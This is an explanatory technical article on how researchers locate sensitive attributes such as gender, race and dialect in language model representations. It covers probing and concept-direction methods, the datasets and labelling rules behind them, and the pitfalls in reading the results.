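# Locating sensitive attributes in language model representations, and testing whether the methods can be trusted

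## What it means to locate a sensitive attribute in a language model

A language model turns every text it processes into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and computes its output from them. Locating a sensitive attribute means finding where those vectors encode a personal characteristic such as gender, race, religion or disability. Researchers look for a combination of the numbers that goes up when a text concerns a woman or a Muslim, for example, or when the dialect of a post suggests something about its author. Each value of an attribute, such as female, Muslim or blind, defines a group. The problem is studied both by interpretability researchers, who study what a model's internal numbers represent, and by fairness researchers, who study whether models treat groups differently.

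The attributes enter the vectors during training, as the model learns to predict the next word across enormous amounts of text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The professor said that" and continues with "he". After enough such sentences, a model may associate professors only with male pronouns. This can happen without anyone defining gender for the model or labeling any text, so the association is an unlabeled pattern in the vectors that researchers have to find.

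### From a text to one vector

The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, put the usual depth at 12 to 96 layers or more. Each layer performs two steps on each token. An attention step mixes in information from other tokens, and a feedforward step passes the result through a small network. Both steps add their output to the vector that was already there, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

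$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feedforward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the token's vector after layer $\ell$. This vector is the token's representation, or hidden state. The starting vector for "surgeon" is the same in every text, but after a few layers the vector for "surgeon" in "She is a surgeon" can also hold information about the pronoun.

Even a small language model has many places where a sensitive attribute could be represented. *It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of gendered language in prompts, used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model with 28 layers and 3,072 numbers in each vector. A 100-token text therefore produces 2,800 vectors, one for each token at each layer, or about 8.6 million numbers.

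A group label usually applies to a whole text, so researchers combine the token vectors at a chosen layer into a single vector, called the text's embedding. This step is called pooling. Mean pooling averages the token vectors. Last-token pooling keeps only the final one, which suits models that process text from left to right, because only the final token's vector can draw on the whole text. Older BERT-type models, which process text in both directions, have a special token whose vector represents the whole text. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), which presents a model for producing text embeddings, also tested a small attention layer with learned weights and found that mean pooling worked best.

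How much the choice of pooling rule matters depends on the concept. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts, such as academic tone and toxicity, in three models. It measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores above a random text without it. The best rule averaged 0.780 and last-token pooling 0.764, but the gap was 0.042 to 0.113 on moderately difficult concepts. Changing how the direction was computed had a larger effect, about 0.15. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), mean pooling beat last-token pooling on sentiment by at most 0.015, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

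### Directions and scores

A concept direction is a vector $w$ that is meant to stand for one concept and has as many entries as a text's representation $h$. The text's concept score, $s = w \cdot h$, is the sum of the products of the matching entries of $w$ and $h$. Some methods also add a constant. Researchers estimate $w$ from labelled texts or short word lists.

An invented example with two numbers per representation shows how this works and one way it can go wrong. Suppose a text's representation gains (1, 0) if the text is about a woman and (0.5, 1) if it is about a nurse. A text about a female nurse gains both.

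| The text is about | Representation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a man, not a nurse | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a male nurse | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| a woman, not a nurse | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| a female nurse | (1.5, 1) | 1.5 | 1 |

Both directions separate the women from the men perfectly. Along (1, 0), any cut-off between 0.5 and 1 separates them. But the score along (1, 0) also rises by half a point when the person is a nurse, while the score along (1, −0.5) does not.

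Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call the vector that a feature adds to the model's numbers its representation vector, here (1, 0). They call the vector used to read the feature back out a probe vector, here (1, −0.5). To keep other features from affecting the reading, the probe vector has to be at right angles to their representation vectors, which it is here, since 1 × 0.5 + (−0.5) × 1 = 0. So "the gender direction" can mean either of two vectors, which coincide only in special cases.

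We should also expect features to overlap, since a model has many more concepts to store than numbers to store them in. Garg and colleagues proved that overlapping features can still be read linearly. The vector length this requires grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features, but roughly with the square of the number active in any one text.

### The linear assumption

All of this assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and gender was one of its first examples. In early word vectors, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if male and female words differed by one fixed vector.

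The linear representation hypothesis does not hold as a general law. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list counterexamples in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, including the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weaker claim that *some* features are directions is nearly impossible to refute, because anyone can reply that a counterexample is not one of those features. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a claim is testable only once it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset.

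How a feature is defined can determine the result. One example is a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to its vectors were only 62–75% accurate at identifying whether a piece was black or white, but 99% accurate at identifying whether it was "mine" or "yours". Gender has the same problem. One study the survey covers changed "king" to "queen", while another examined sentences about a nurse, and both called the feature gender.

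Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026), in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, directly compared linear and non-linear methods for sensitive attributes. They trained a linear classifier and a small non-linear network on the same embeddings, across eight datasets and a wide range of models. The linear classifier did slightly better overall, but the difference hardly matters in practice (Cohen's d = 0.079, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small). The non-linear network did better on Jigsaw, a large collection of online comments (d = 0.47), and on tweets labelled by dialect (d = 0.55). Schröder et al. recommend trying linear methods first, partly because most bias datasets are too small for more flexible ones. That seems right as a working rule. The comparison is weaker as evidence about how models encode these attributes, because similar scores are hard to interpret when both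 are low, as they were on two of the hate-speech datasets.

### Why anyone wants the location

A fairness audit compares a model's outputs between groups. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses demographic parity, the difference between two groups in how often the model gives a certain output. To compute it, an auditor has to know which group each input belongs to, but most text comes without that information.

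A reliable concept score could supply the missing labels, and researchers call such machine-made labels pseudo-labels. There is a precedent in medical imaging, where existing predictors in *FairLLaVA* (2026) inferred patients' sex from chest X-rays with an AUROC above 0.95 on two collections. Labeling text this way is harder because most online comments don't mention any group, whereas every chest X-ray comes from a patient who has a sex and an age.

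*Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models* (Schröder, Schulz and Hammer, 2025) also aims to attribute a model's decisions to a sensitive attribute without needing labels for every text. This matters most in high-stakes settings. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) gives the example of healthcare, where a text may state or only imply a patient's race.

Other researchers want to locate a sensitive attribute so that they can delete it from the embeddings, a common way to reduce bias. Schröder and colleagues (2026) warn that this can backfire because an attribute such as dialect both reveals something about a speaker's identity and provides context that a model may need to understand the speaker.

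They also hope that a failed search could expose a minority that the model represents poorly. But they acknowledge that weak results may also occur because the labels are inconsistent or because the method is too simple for the way the model encodes the attribute. A failed search alone therefore doesn't show that the model represents the minority poorly.

### Why sensitive attributes are harder than other concepts

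Methods for finding concepts were mostly developed to identify the ones that matter most for a given task, and a sensitive attribute should not be among them. A classifier that detects toxic comments, for example, should depend little on the religion a comment mentions, so a method that looks for the most important concepts can't be expected to pick out religion.

The attributes are also sparse. Schröder and colleagues (2025) note that most of the Jigsaw comments have no identity label. A classifier can therefore be right nearly all the time by always answering "no", which complicates both training and scoring.

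The target is also hard to define. Schröder and colleagues wanted "identity concepts" that respond both when a text mentions a protected group and when its style hints at the author's identity. These are different things, and classifiers using race concepts learned from texts that *mention* race almost completely failed on tweets labelled by *dialect*.

### Four claims behind the word "located"

A researcher who reports locating gender in a model may be making any of four claims. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one often does not support the next.

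The most modest claim is that a classifier can predict the attribute from the vector. Researchers test this by measuring the classifier's accuracy on texts held out from training. In *It's How You Ask*, a classifier predicted the gender of the name at the end of a message with 72% accuracy, and whether the wording followed patterns associated with women or with men with 99% accuracy. Even high accuracy must be compared with a baseline. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) stresses the need for control tasks, because a strong classifier can score well for reasons that have little to do with what the model encodes.

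A stronger claim is that the direction transfers, meaning it still works on texts from a different source. Testing this requires a second dataset. Schröder and colleagues (2025) measured F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that belong to the group with the share of the group's texts that get flagged. On BIOS, a set of biographies with gender labels, directions from logistic regression reached an F1 of 0.91 when trained on other BIOS biographies and 0.45 when trained on different data. The labels in BIOS come from pronouns, so a direction learned there may pick up "he" and "she" and little else about gender.

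The direction must also be specific, meaning that it tracks this attribute and not something that tends to accompany it. In the invented example, (1, 0) passes every accuracy test, but the score along it still changes with nursing. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows how this can happen in general. Let $T$ be the target and $N$ a correlated attribute, each 0 or 1, and take the score $T + \alpha N$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Texts with the target score at least 1 and all others at most $\alpha$, so the AUROC is perfect, yet the score changes when only $N$ does. Testing on a second dataset won't reveal the problem if the same correlation holds there, as it well might for women and nursing. A test of specificity has to hold the target fixed and vary the other attribute. Klein did this with edited biographies, using occupation as the target. Among directions that separated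 surgeons from nurses equally well, changing only the person's gender moved the score by 9% to 42% of the gap between the two professions.

The last claim is that the model uses the attribute when it computes its output. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation (from text to vector) from its use (from vector to output). Probes test only formation. To test use, a researcher has to intervene and see whether the output changes. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, studied how Mistral-7B predicts the survey answers of demographic groups. In some parts of the model, the distances between groups resembled the real differences of opinion in Pew surveys, with correlations of up to 0.63. Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the predicted answers by less than 2% of their error. The sign-off names in *It's How You Ask* likewise left a readable trace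 in the vectors but had no effect on the model's outputs.

Intervening with a vector that gives a clean reading of one attribute can also alter other attributes. In the two-number example, the vector (1, −0.5) gave a clean reading of gender, but adding it to a representation is the same as adding 1.25 of "woman" and subtracting half of "nurse". If the output then changes, either could be the cause.

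## Choosing the texts, the groups and the labels

The meaning of a concept direction depends on the labels used to fit or score it. A label such as "female" or "Black" can mean that a text mentions the group, that it attacks the group, or that a member of the group wrote it. Existing datasets use all three meanings, often for groups with the same name.

### Mention, target and author

"The library hired a Muslim architect" mentions a group without hostility. A rater who marks every religion in a text would label it "Muslim", while one who marks only the targets of hostility would leave it blank.

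*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", which most listeners take to imply that women are less qualified, even though it contains no insult.

*Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016) gives the tweet "I be tripping bruh" as an example of African-American English, in which "be" can mark a habit. The tweet doesn't mention or attack any group, so a group label on it can only be about its author.

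These rules can also give the same text different labels. One tweet in *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) begins "soon white people will not be a majority anywhere". It mentions white people, but the annotator gave its target as "minorities". For a probe of the concept "white", the tweet is a positive example under the mention rule and a negative one under the target rule.

### Where the labels came from

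Schröder and colleagues (2026) used eight datasets, and the labels came about very differently in each.

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) built the BIOS dataset by searching an archive of web pages for lines that start with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. The search found 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers. The researchers inferred each person's gender from the pronouns, so the label describes the subject of the biography. The subject is often also the author, because people tend to write their own biographies in the third person, but the researchers could not be sure of this in every case.

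They also removed first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the texts. An occupation classifier trained on the stripped texts still classified men and women in the same occupation correctly at different rates, so the remaining words carried some information about gender. Anyone who uses BIOS to look for a gender direction has to decide whether to remove these words too.

Blodgett and colleagues labelled the tweets in TwitterAAE with a statistical model rather than by hand. They took 59.2 million tweets from 2013 that came with a location, and looked up the racial make-up of each tweet's census block group, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people. They then fitted the model to find which words went with which neighbourhoods. If it assigned at least 80% of a user's words to the African-American vocabulary, all of that user's tweets went into the African-American-aligned corpus.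 A parallel rule produced the white-aligned corpus.

The labels do track the dialect, since the habitual "be" is about 12 times as common in the African-American-aligned tweets. But the label is assigned to the user, so a tweet with no dialect features can still carry it. The labels also depend partly on vocabulary, so a probe might score well just by recovering the labelling model's word list. The dialect can't stand in for race either, because, as Blodgett and colleagues point out, not all African Americans speak it and not all of its speakers are African American.

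The most direct way to label authors is to ask them. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used 8,011 conversations from PRISM and 26,521 from the Community Alignment Dataset, two collections of chatbot conversations whose participants had reported their own characteristics. Even then, a label such as gender can be attached to text that the participant didn't write. In three quarters of the Community Alignment conversations, the participant started from an opening prompt that the researchers supplied, such as a request for popular cafes in Pondicherry.

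Jigsaw is the main source of mention labels. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, had crowd raters judge the toxicity of 1.8 million online comments. For about 450,000 of these, raters also picked from a fixed list to answer questions such as which genders the comment refers to. Models from earlier rounds had preselected some of the 450,000 so that raters would often see identity content. The group shares therefore probably overstate how often people mention these groups online. The other 1.35 million comments have no identity labels because raters weren't asked the identity questions about them. Treating these comments as negatives would put an unknown number of real mentions in the negative class.

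SBIC and ImplicitHate both label the group that a post targets. Sap and colleagues drew SBIC's 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites, and three crowd workers annotated each one. Workers were asked about groups only if they had marked the post as possibly offensive, and they then chose a group from a list or typed one in. A friendly post about Muslims would therefore get no group label, so a "Muslim" probe trained on SBIC learns to detect hostile posts about Muslims rather than posts about Muslims in general.

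For ImplicitHate, ElSherief and colleagues collected tweets from prominent US hate groups and removed those with explicit keywords. The dataset has 22,584 tweets, but only the 6,346 that annotators judged implicitly hateful have a target label. Two annotators each typed in the target of these tweets as free text.

The three remaining datasets contain text written to measure bias. For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) paid US crowd workers to write a sentence that states or violates a stereotype about a disadvantaged group, then copy it, replacing that group with an advantaged one. Five other workers checked each pair, and 1,508 of 2,000 pairs passed. For *StereoSet*, Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) gave each writer a term such as "Arab" and asked for a context with a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated continuation, so the label existed before the text.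 *WinoQueer* (Felkner, Jang and colleagues, 2023) combines 11 sentence templates with names, pronouns, group words and 182 predicates taken from a survey of 295 LGBTQ+ people about stereotypes that had harmed them.

| Dataset | What the label records | Who or what produced it | Size | Groups and shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS | Gender of the person described | Pronouns | 397,340 biographies | Female and male; the balance varies widely by occupation |
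| TwitterAAE | Dialect of the user | A model of census data and wording | About 8.1 million tweets | African-American-aligned 10%, white-aligned 90% |
| Jigsaw | Any mention | Crowd raters | About 450,000 comments with identity labels | Female 11.9%, male 9.9%, homosexual 2.4%, transgender 0.6%, heterosexual 0.3%; also race, religion and disability |
| SBIC | Target | Three crowd workers for each post | 44,671 posts | 1,414 different groups, most often defined by gender or sexuality, race or ethnicity, and culture or origin |
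| ImplicitHate | Target | Two annotators for each tweet | 22,584 tweets | Free-text groups; 28% of tweets have a target |
| CrowS-Pairs | Group the sentence is about | The writer and five checkers | 1,508 pairs | Race 34.2%, gender 17.4%, socioeconomic status 11.4%, nationality 10.5%, religion 7.0%, age 5.8%, sexual orientation 5.6%, appearance 4.2%, disability 4.0% |
| StereoSet | Group the sentence is about | The term given to the writer | 16,995 sets of three | Race 45%, profession 37%, gender 11%, religion 7% |
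| WinoQueer | Group the sentence is about | The template | 45,540 pairs | Nine LGBTQ+ groups, each paired with straight or cisgender counterparts |

The Jigsaw shares are counts divided by 450,000, and one comment can count towards several groups. The CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet shares are for whole attributes, so the 7.0% for religion in CrowS-Pairs is 105 pairs across all religions, and any single religion has fewer.

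### Template pairs and natural text

The attraction of a pair is that almost everything in it stays fixed. Let $h(t, a)$ be the embedding of a sentence $t$ with the group word $a$ in it. In the difference

$$h(t, \text{bisexual}) - h(t, \text{straight})$$

the topic, length and tone of the sentence should largely cancel, leaving the effect of the group word. Natural text offers no such control. Comments that mention women differ from other comments in subject, in length and in how angry they are.

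The control depends on the quality of the pairs, however, and some pairs in CrowS-Pairs change more than they should. In one pair about sexual orientation, Danny's partner is James in one sentence and Judy in the other, so the only marker of orientation is the gender of a first name. A pair filed under disability replaces "mentally ill people" with "white people", which swaps one attribute for another. Another pair contrasts people from "the Middle East" with people from "the Canada", and a probe could separate those two by grammar alone. Group words also differ in how common they are. Nangia and colleagues designed their bias score to allow for this, since "John" may be more frequent than "Shaniqua" in a model's training text, but a probe trained on the embeddings has no such correction.

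Templates are also repetitive. WinoQueer's 45,540 pairs come from 11 templates, and every sentence about a bisexual person appears once opposite "straight" and once opposite "heterosexual". If a researcher splits the sentences at random, near-copies land in both the training and test sets, and the probe can score almost perfectly by spotting the group word. Keeping whole templates or predicates out of training makes the test harder. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) adds that short, isolated sentences like those in CrowS-Pairs can't capture bias that depends on context.

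Borkan and colleagues compared the two kinds of text directly, though for toxicity classifiers rather than probes. They scored an older and a newer version of a classifier on 77,000 template sentences with 50 identity terms, and on the Jigsaw comments. They measured how often a harmless text about a group scored as less toxic than a toxic text from outside the group. On template sentences with the word "homosexual", this rose from 43% with the older version to 91% with the newer one. Results on real comments of all lengths changed much less. The groups that fared worst in the templates also tended to fare worst in the comments, so templates seem useful for identifying which groups are affected but much less useful for measuring how big the problem is.

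One reason for the gap is that a template contains only the terms its designer thought of, whereas Jigsaw's raters could also mark "same-sex marriage" or "people who do not believe in any god".

### Who falls outside the categories

BIOS labels only two genders, and De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that this erases people who fit neither. The labels also don't identify transgender people as a group, since a trans woman whose biography says "she" is counted among the women. Felkner and colleagues cite a review of 176 papers on gender bias in language technology, almost none of which allowed for nonbinary people. Many of those papers also confused the gender of words with the gender of people. Jigsaw does better by listing "transgender" and "other gender" beside "male" and "female", but a comment about a trans woman may get one label or two, depending on the rater.

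The racial categories are mostly American. Blodgett and colleagues began with four from the US census: non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic Black, Hispanic of any race, and Asian. The vocabulary their model learned for "Asian" contained many foreign-language words, and its use correlated at only 0.29 with the Asian share of users' neighbourhoods, against 0.83 to 0.87 for the other three. They were also unsure what the model had learned for "Hispanic", so they released only the African-American-aligned and white-aligned tweets. A "race" direction from TwitterAAE therefore contrasts only those two categories and gives no information about other groups.

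Categories don't carry over well between datasets. StereoSet treats "Arab" as a race, but Jigsaw's list has no such option, so a rater would have to choose "other race or ethnicity". Options like that one and "other religion" are also poor targets for a probe. The people they cover share little except that their groups aren't listed, and there is no obvious reason for a model to represent them along one direction.

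Labelling is also difficult when people belong to several groups. Nangia and colleagues asked for a single tag on each pair because allowing several made the tags much less reliable. If a writer tags a stereotype about Black women as "race", the sentence becomes a negative example for gender, even though it is about women.

### What disagreement does to a probe

SBIC's annotators named exactly the same target group 80.2% of the time, but some agreement happens by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this, was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The correction matters most for rare labels. Annotators agreed 94% of the time on whether the author of a post belonged to the group it targeted, yet alpha was only 0.17. About 5% of the answers were "yes", and two people who said "yes" at random that often would already agree about 90% of the time.

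Annotation errors can lower a probe's score much more for a rare group than for a common one. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 texts mention a group. Annotators catch 80 of them and wrongly mark 1% of the other 9,900, which adds 99 false labels. More than half of the 179 positive labels are then wrong. A perfect probe would flag exactly the 100 texts that mention the group, but only 80 of them are labelled positive, so its F1 would be 0.57. With the same error rates and 5,000 texts that mention the group, its F1 would be 0.88. A low score for a small group may therefore reflect label errors alone.

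Random labeling errors tend to average out as the training data grow, but errors that annotators share remain, because the probe learns them as part of the concept. Of SBIC's annotators, 82% were white and 4% were Black, so a "Black" direction learned from SBIC largely reflects what white annotators thought was aimed at Black people.

Majority votes hide much of the disagreement between annotators. When ElSherief and colleagues had three crowd workers sort tweets into explicit hate, implicit hate and neither, at least two agreed on 95.3% of tweets, but all three agreed on only 45.6%. About half the tweets therefore had one dissenter, but the majority labels don't show which ones. If the dataset's builder keeps the individual votes, a researcher can give contested texts less weight or test the probe only on the uncontested ones.

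Researchers also have to reduce the 1,414 groups named in SBIC's free-text answers to a short list of categories and decide, for instance, whether "immigrants" counts as a race, a nationality or neither.

### Dropping small groups

Schröder and colleagues (2025) kept only the groups in Jigsaw and CrowS-Pairs with a minimum number of positive texts, to avoid random effects. CrowS-Pairs, for example, has only 60 pairs about disability, so a four-fold split leaves 15 for each test, and these cover several different disabilities.

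The paper doesn't state the minimum, and this choice can affect which groups are studied. In Jigsaw, a minimum of 2,000 comments would keep "transgender" (2,499) and drop "heterosexual" (1,291), while a minimum of 3,000 would drop both.

Small groups are also dropped at other stages. Borkan and colleagues chose Jigsaw's identity list partly so that each group would have enough examples. This excluded some groups before any rater saw a comment. Neplenbroek and colleagues left out participants who answered "Other" or did not disclose the characteristic in question.

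If a rare group is dropped, nobody learns anything about it, though it may be the group that most needs an audit. Dropping it also inflates the average score, since trained probes tend to do best on frequent groups. If the group's texts stay in the data without their label, they also distort the training of the other probes. Comments about Hindus, for example, are then treated as "no religion" and used as negative examples for the probes for other religions.

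Merging small groups into a bigger one avoids the empty cells, but it assumes that the model treats them alike. WinoQueer gives reason to doubt that. Felkner and colleagues measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a stereotype about an LGBTQ+ group than to the same stereotype about its straight or cisgender counterpart, where 50% is neutral. One version of BERT scored 64% overall, but 92% for transgender people and 27% for pansexual people. These results concern outputs, not directions, but they suggest that a single "LGBTQ+" direction is a risky simplification.

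### What a dataset builder has to record

The labelling rule should be specific enough for a stranger to apply it to a new text. For example, "at least two of three raters ticked Black when asked which races the comment refers to" is specific enough, but "Race: Black" is not. The record should also include who the raters were, what they saw, and how their free-text answers were sorted into groups. A blank label needs its own code, because it can mean that raters found no group, that nobody asked them, or that someone later removed the label.

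Researchers should also be clear about whether a label belongs to a text, a pair or a person, since this determines how to split the data. For example, Neplenbroek and colleagues kept all of a participant's conversations on the same side of each split, so that a probe could not score well by recognising individuals.

ElSherief and colleagues added posts from other datasets, including SBIC, to the rarer categories of ImplicitHate. A researcher who trains on SBIC and tests on ImplicitHate should therefore remove any shared posts before treating the result as evidence of transfer.

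The builder should count each group in the files used, before and after any filtering, because published totals can be unreliable. StereoSet's counts by attribute add up to 17,711, more than its stated total of 16,995, and Nadeem and colleagues held back three quarters of the terms as a hidden test set. Schröder and colleagues (2026) adjusted labels in the three written datasets to suit their task, so the original counts may not match what they trained on. They also cite a 2018 paper on parsing tweets as the source of TwitterAAE, while their 2025 study cites the 2016 corpus, so it is unclear whether the two studies used the same tweets.

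## Estimating a direction from labelled texts or word lists

### Subtracting averages

The simplest way to estimate a concept direction is to average the embeddings of texts that have the group label, average the embeddings of texts that don't, and subtract:

$$w = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h_x - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h_x$$

Here $A$ is the set of texts with the label, $B$ is the set without it, and $h_x$ is the embedding of text $x$ at the chosen layer. This is the difference of class means, which requires no training. *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) calls it the most widely used way to compute vectors for steering (changing a representation while the model runs).

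Its weakness is that $w$ contains everything that differs on average between the two sets. In the two-number example, a text gains (1, 0) if it is about a woman and (0.5, 1) if it is about a nurse. Suppose half of the women in the data are nurses but only a tenth of the men are. The women's average is (1.25, 0.5), the men's is (0.05, 0.1), and the difference is (1.2, 0.4). Along this direction a male nurse scores 1.0 and a woman who isn't a nurse scores 1.2, so they are hard to tell apart. The male nurse would score higher if the shares of nurses among women and men differed by more than 67 percentage points instead of 40.

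Balancing the data helps. If equal shares of women and men are nurses, the difference is exactly (1, 0), the vector that the model adds for "woman". *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) used similarly balanced data, though to train linear classifiers. In its 2,500 synthetic conversations, users state their gender (male or female), race (Black or white) and class (rich or poor), and the conversations are spread evenly over the combinations. Women in this data are no more likely than men to be Black or poor, so a gender direction estimated from it can't pick up race or class through such a correlation. It can still pick up anything that the designers didn't balance, such as occupation.

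### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs) for image classifiers. To find the CAV for "striped", they collected pictures of striped things and random pictures, and recorded the network's internal numbers for each picture. They then trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The CAV is the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

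For text, the classifier is usually a logistic regression. It gives text $k$ the probability $p_k = \sigma(w \cdot h_k + b)$ of having the concept, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big[y_k \log p_k + (1-y_k)\log(1-p_k)\Big]$$

where $y_k$ is 1 if the text has the label and 0 otherwise. The weight vector $w$ is the CAV. Schröder and colleagues (2025) trained one such classifier for each group, with every text outside the group as a negative example. This scheme, called one-versus-rest, lets a comment that mentions both men and women count as a positive example for both.

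Logistic regression can give a different direction from the difference of means, even on balanced data. In the nurse example, the direction (1, 0) leaves a gap of 0.5 between the lowest-scoring woman and the highest-scoring man. Scaled to the same length, (1, −0.5) leaves a gap of 0.89, the widest possible. When the groups are perfectly separable, logistic regression with little or no penalty on large weights comes close to this widest gap, so here it finds the direction whose scores depend on gender but not on nursing.

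The strength of the penalty, which researchers often treat as a technical detail, affects whether a CAV points in a different direction from the difference of means. A strong penalty keeps $w$ close to zero, where the classifier gives all texts nearly the same probability and the loss falls fastest along the difference of means. A heavily penalised CAV is therefore a scaled-down difference of means.

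The main danger with CAVs is that almost any set of labelled examples produces one. If an embedding has 3,072 numbers, a linear classifier can perfectly separate up to 3,073 texts however they are labelled, barring unlucky alignments among their embeddings. A classifier trained on a few hundred texts with random labels would therefore reach 100% training accuracy and produce a CAV that doesn't represent any concept.

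To test for this, Kim and colleagues retrained the CAV, typically 500 times, each time against a new batch of random examples. For each CAV, they computed how often a small step along it raised the network's score for a class such as "zebra". They kept the concept only if this share differed significantly from 0.5 across the runs. The test is a poor fit for sensitive attributes, because a valid "Muslim" direction would fail it if a toxicity classifier's scores rightly didn't depend on religion. A better test of whether a direction locates anything is to shuffle the labels and check that accuracy on unseen texts falls to chance.

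Another check is to sort examples by their score and look at the top ones. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes. Someone with a "disability" direction could read the fifty highest-scoring comments to see whether they are about disability, illness or hospitals.

The meaning of a CAV also depends on its negative examples. In Jigsaw, most of the comments that don't mention Muslims don't mention any religion, so a classifier can separate most of the examples by detecting religion in general. Kim and colleagues suggested training a classifier to separate two related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, and called the resulting vector a relative CAV. A Muslim-versus-Christian vector would ignore whatever the two have in common, but its score would mean little for a comment about neither group.

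Fitting a CAV doesn't take much data. Some of the experiments by Kim and colleagues used only 30 images for a concept. A direction fitted to so few examples may not be reliable, though, because a classifier can easily separate small samples.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) learns its concepts together with another task. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), one such task is grading arthritis. A network $g$ turns an input $x$ into scores for named concepts such as bone spurs, and a second network $f$ predicts the severity from those scores alone. Joint training fits both networks at once by minimising

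$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g(x_i), c_i\big) \Big]$$

The first term penalises wrong answers on the task and the second penalises wrong concept scores. The number $\lambda$ controls how much the concepts count.

This design doesn't work for a sensitive attribute without changes. If the task is to predict someone's occupation and the only concepts are "male" and "female", $f$ has almost nothing to go on. Schröder and colleagues (2025) put a second, unconstrained layer beside the layer of identity concepts. Leaving out details, the model computes

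$$c = W_c h + b_c, \qquad u = W_u h + b_u, \qquad \hat{y} = \text{MLP}(c, u)$$

where $h$ is the text's embedding, $c$ holds one score for each group and $u$ holds numbers with no assigned meaning. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small non-linear network that predicts the occupation or the toxicity from both. The concept loss applies only to $c$, with $\lambda = 0.5$, and each row of $W_c$ is a concept direction.

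The language model stays fixed. Without the task loss, a CBM would be a set of one-versus-rest linear classifiers on the embeddings, which are CAVs. Adding the task loss lets the task influence the directions, which can be harmful. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) notes that joint training often gives the best task accuracy but can make concepts drift from their intended meaning. Training the concepts first and the task afterwards avoids most of this drift.

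The drift is called leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that had to predict "male" and stored the name of a basketball team in the score for its "young" concept because that helped with the task. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage as a learned concept score carrying more information about the task label than the true concept label does. With BIOS, a researcher could check whether the "female" score predicts occupation better than the actual gender label. If it does, the direction also encodes information about occupation. Measuring concept accuracy alone won't reveal leakage, because even accurate concepts can leak.

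The side layer should help because information about occupation can reach the MLP through $u$ instead of through the gender scores. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), Sawada and Nakamura proposed adding unlabelled concepts because they thought leakage came from the bottleneck being too small. Such side layers also raise accuracy, which is why *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) treats them as a response to the limits of a fixed concept list.

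However, the MLP can ignore the named concepts, which would be a serious flaw in a model built to explain its predictions. This matters less for locating an attribute, because the concept loss still trains each score to match its label. But if a CBM predicts occupation well, that is no evidence that it uses gender to do so.

CBMs also need the most labels. Every training text should have both a group label and a task label, so Schröder and colleagues could train them only on BIOS and Jigsaw.

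### Bias subspaces from word lists

Word lists can replace labelled texts. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) used 300-dimensional word vectors trained on Google News and ten word pairs, such as she–he, woman–man and Mary–John. Subtracting one word's vector from the other's in each pair gives ten differences. These aren't parallel, because some words have other uses (such as "man" in "man the station"), each pair has its own associations, and the vectors are noisy.

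The researchers therefore looked for the direction that the ten differences share. Let $d_1, \dots, d_{10}$ be the differences, each scaled to length one. The first principal component is the unit vector $g$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} (g \cdot d_i)^2$$

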